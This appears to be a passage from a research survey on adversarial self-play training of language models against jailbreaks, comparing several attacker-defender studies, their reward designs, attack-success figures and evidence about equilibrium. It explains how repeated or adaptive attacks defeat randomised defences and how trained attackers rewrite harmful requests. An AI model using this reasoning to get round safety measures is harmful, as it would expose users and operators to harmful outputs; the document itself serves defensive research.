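*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) showed that this game has no pure equilibrium, and that a random mixture of classifiers can outperform any single one in the worst case. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee then equals the highest the attacker can guarantee, as in von Neumann's theorem, and gave the first algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers that comes close to this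 value. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) still described several general methods for finding mixed equilibria as impractical or infeasible for this game.

These results concern the average outcome of a single attack. A penalty taker gets one kick, but an attacker can often try again, and one success may be enough. If each independent try succeeds with probability 5%, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

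1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. To keep the chance over 50 tries down to 5%, the defender would have to reduce it to about 0.1% per try.

Randomising may help very little if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, and the attacker knows a prompt that always defeats the first version and never the second. If the developer picks a version at random for each reply, the prompt has a 50% chance of working on a single try, but the chance that it fails ten times in a row is only about one in a thousand.

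A randomised defence is more useful when failed attempts can hurt the attacker. If every failed try in the 5% example carried a 20% chance of a permanent block, the attacker would succeed before being blocked only about 21% of the time. Randomising also helps when each success does separate damage, because the average number of successes then matters more than whether there is at least one.

Real attempts are not independent. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a defender on 158 harmful requests, using ten attack strategies for each. Overall, 37.5% of the attempts worked, and at least one worked for 79.1% of the requests. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one would have worked for 99% of the requests. The gap suggests that some requests are much harder than others, so attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

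Attackers can also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before making the next. Given the same number of attempts, the second attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

### Training attacker and defender together

Liu and colleagues train a single model to play both roles. In each game, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender sees only the new version. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses the same number of points. Both roles also earn rewards for following a set format, and the attacker earns them for staying faithful to the original request. After each batch of games, the algorithm updates the model using both roles'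 results.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. Game theory predicts something like this, because there is always a pure best response to a fixed opponent. In self-play, where the defender kept changing, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks is itself unsafe. They train a separate model for each role and update both at every step. A judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time, which they consider more reliable.

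They also reject zero-sum rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither safe guidance nor a useful answer. Their attacker instead earns its reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one, so neither player benefits from gibberish.

Three studies from 2026 also use separate models but train them in turn, freezing one while the other learns:

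- **Wen and colleagues** give the two players opposite rewards for harmful replies and wrong refusals, and the attacker an extra reward for correct formatting.
- **Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend***, switch between the models every ten steps. The attacker earns rewards for harmful replies and for well-constructed prompts, and the defender for safe replies and for helpful answers to ordinary questions.
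- **Yu and colleagues** keep Wen and colleagues' rewards and add one for attack diversity. They sort attacks into 120 types and pay the attacker more for the rarer ones. The defender also practises against earlier attacks that worked, so that it does not forget how to resist them.

All five studies trained the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection. Attack success is the percentage of these prompts that drew a harmful reply. The studies used different judges to decide which replies were harmful, so only large differences between their results are informative.

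| | Attack success before training | After training | Evidence about equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86% | 49% | A theorem about play at equilibrium |
| Paulus and colleagues | 70% | 9% | An exact solution of an idealised game |
| Wen and colleagues | 70% | 20% | Matches between attackers and defenders from the same run |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 86% | 32% | Rewards that stopped changing |
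| Yu and colleagues | 70% | 7% | Matches between attackers and defenders from the same run |

Every method made the model much safer on this test, but none of the studies measured exploitability. The test uses a fixed list of prompts, so it doesn't show how the defender would do against the most damaging attacker.

Much of the improvement also came without an opponent that kept learning. When Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker only to use the right format, attack success still fell from 70% to 17%, compared with 9% when the attacker learned to attack. Wen and colleagues' defender resisted attacks slightly better after training against a frozen attacker than against an adapting one (attacks succeeded 13% of the time instead of 20%), but it answered only 81% of the harmless prompts in another test, compared with 94.5%. In their study, the adapting attacker mainly improved the balance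 between safety and helpfulness.

### When the payoffs no longer cancel

A game is general-sum if its payoffs need not add up to a fixed total. Red-teaming becomes general-sum if the defender is rewarded for helpfulness with points that the attacker does not lose, or if the attacker is rewarded for diversity with points that the defender does not lose. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem with helpfulness by making the attacker lose whenever the defender answers a harmless prompt.

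Such rewards change which attacks the defender learns to resist. In Yu and colleagues' scheme, the diversity bonus is at most 1 point for an attack that succeeds and half as much for one that fails. Suppose the attacker otherwise scores 1 for success and −1 for failure. A familiar attack that works 10% of the time scores −0.8 on average. A new attack that works only 5% of the time scores −0.9 plus a bonus of about 0.53, or roughly −0.38. Training therefore favors the new attack, but a real attacker who cares only about success would use the familiar one. Training the defender against stored attacks reduces this problem.

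Some extra rewards preserve the zero-sum guarantees. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender earns its helpfulness reward on ordinary questions that the attacker never touches. If the game is otherwise zero-sum, subtracting that reward from the attacker's payoff would make it fully zero-sum without changing any of the attacker's choices. The game with the helpfulness reward therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. But the minimax guarantee would cover the defender's combined score for safety and helpfulness, so a defender could accept some harm in exchange for being more helpful.

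This argument fails when the extra reward depends on both players' choices. Yu and colleagues' diversity bonus depends on whether the attack succeeds, and Paulus and colleagues' attacker and defender can both do badly in the same exchange. In these games, even if both models reach an equilibrium, the defender has no guarantee against an attacker with other aims, and low regret doesn't ensure that average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

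Paulus and colleagues do solve an idealised version of their game, in which each model can choose any probabilities but pays a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. In equilibrium, the defender's probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to

(original probability of *y*) × *e*^(*R*/β),

where *R* is the defender's reward for the reply and β sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker's strategy does not appear in this formula. The defender still randomises, but only because the penalty keeps it close to the original model, not because it needs to keep the attacker guessing.

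Even this equilibrium may be unsafe against repeated attempts. Suppose β is 0.1 (the value used in training), the original model gives a harmful reply half the time, and a safe reply earns 0.5 more than a harmful one. The equilibrium defender then gives the harmful reply 0.7% of the time. An attacker who sends the same prompt 50 times has about a 29% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

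### Did any of these systems reach equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence. As a sign that training worked, they report that the defender's replies to its own attacker became almost 100% harmless. But when an outside program attacked their three trained Qwen models over several messages, it succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests. These attacks were harder to resist than the single exchanges used in training, but the result shows that a defender's record against its training partner may be weak evidence of how it will do against other attackers.

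Wen and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and defender models during training and matched them against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved at first, but further progress became harder, which they interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. The same pattern could also appear if the attacker had got worse.

Tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that this happened. They gave several attackers the same 600 harmful requests and measured how often each attacker succeeded against different defenders.

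| Attacker | Against Wen and colleagues' defender | Against Yu and colleagues' defender | Average against four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% | 10.3% | 33.5% |
| Wen and colleagues', fully trained | 3.8% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| Yu and colleagues', fully trained | 16.3% | 5.3% | 67.7% |

Wen and colleagues' fully trained attacker did worse than the untrained one against every defender, including the one it trained with. In equilibrium, an attacker should not gain by going back to its untrained behaviour. The result is strong evidence against equilibrium, though not a strict disproof, because formatting and harmless requests also affect the attacker's reward.

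The same test casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' pair of models. Their trained attacker did very well against other models, but against its training partner it succeeded half as often as the untrained attacker did. They attribute the low rate to a strong defender, which is reasonable, but the untrained attacker's higher rate shows that the trained one had not found the best available response. The trained attacker's diversity bonus may explain part of the gap.

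Stable rewards are weak evidence that an attacker and defender have reached a mixed equilibrium. In work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, rewards settled after about 500 steps, while the attacker came to rely on a narrow set of approaches. The researchers suggest that this narrow range may be why the defender remained weak against unfamiliar attacks.

Attacks can succeed more often while becoming less harmful. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of training, while the harmfulness score of the replies it obtained fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender's average score against five other kinds of attack improved from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115, where lower is safer. The gains shrank, but three rounds are too few to establish convergence.

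Red-teaming researchers were already measuring exploitability in 2023. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), Ma, Yang and colleagues trained populations of attackers and defenders to reduce it. However, a result within a population covers only the strategies in that population. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that the smaller game between members of a population only approximates the full game, and that the quality of the approximation depends entirely on which strategies the population includes.

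A better test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, as researchers did with the Go programs. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) does this in a different security game, between an eavesdropper on a quantum communication line and a program that tries to detect it. The study trains a new attacker after every round to check whether the detection rate settles, and finds no convergence. It also retrains attackers against an unchanged defender to see how much of the variation comes from the training procedure.

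Wallace and colleagues' experiment comes closest to such a test for leading language models. They trained an attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned rewards for valid, successful attacks, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

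From GPT-5.2 onwards, OpenAI had trained each new model against earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-Red still found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. Those models had therefore learned to resist the attackers they trained against, but could still be exploited. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It called GPT-5.6 its most robust model yet against this kind of attack, but acknowledged that robustness "remains far from solved".
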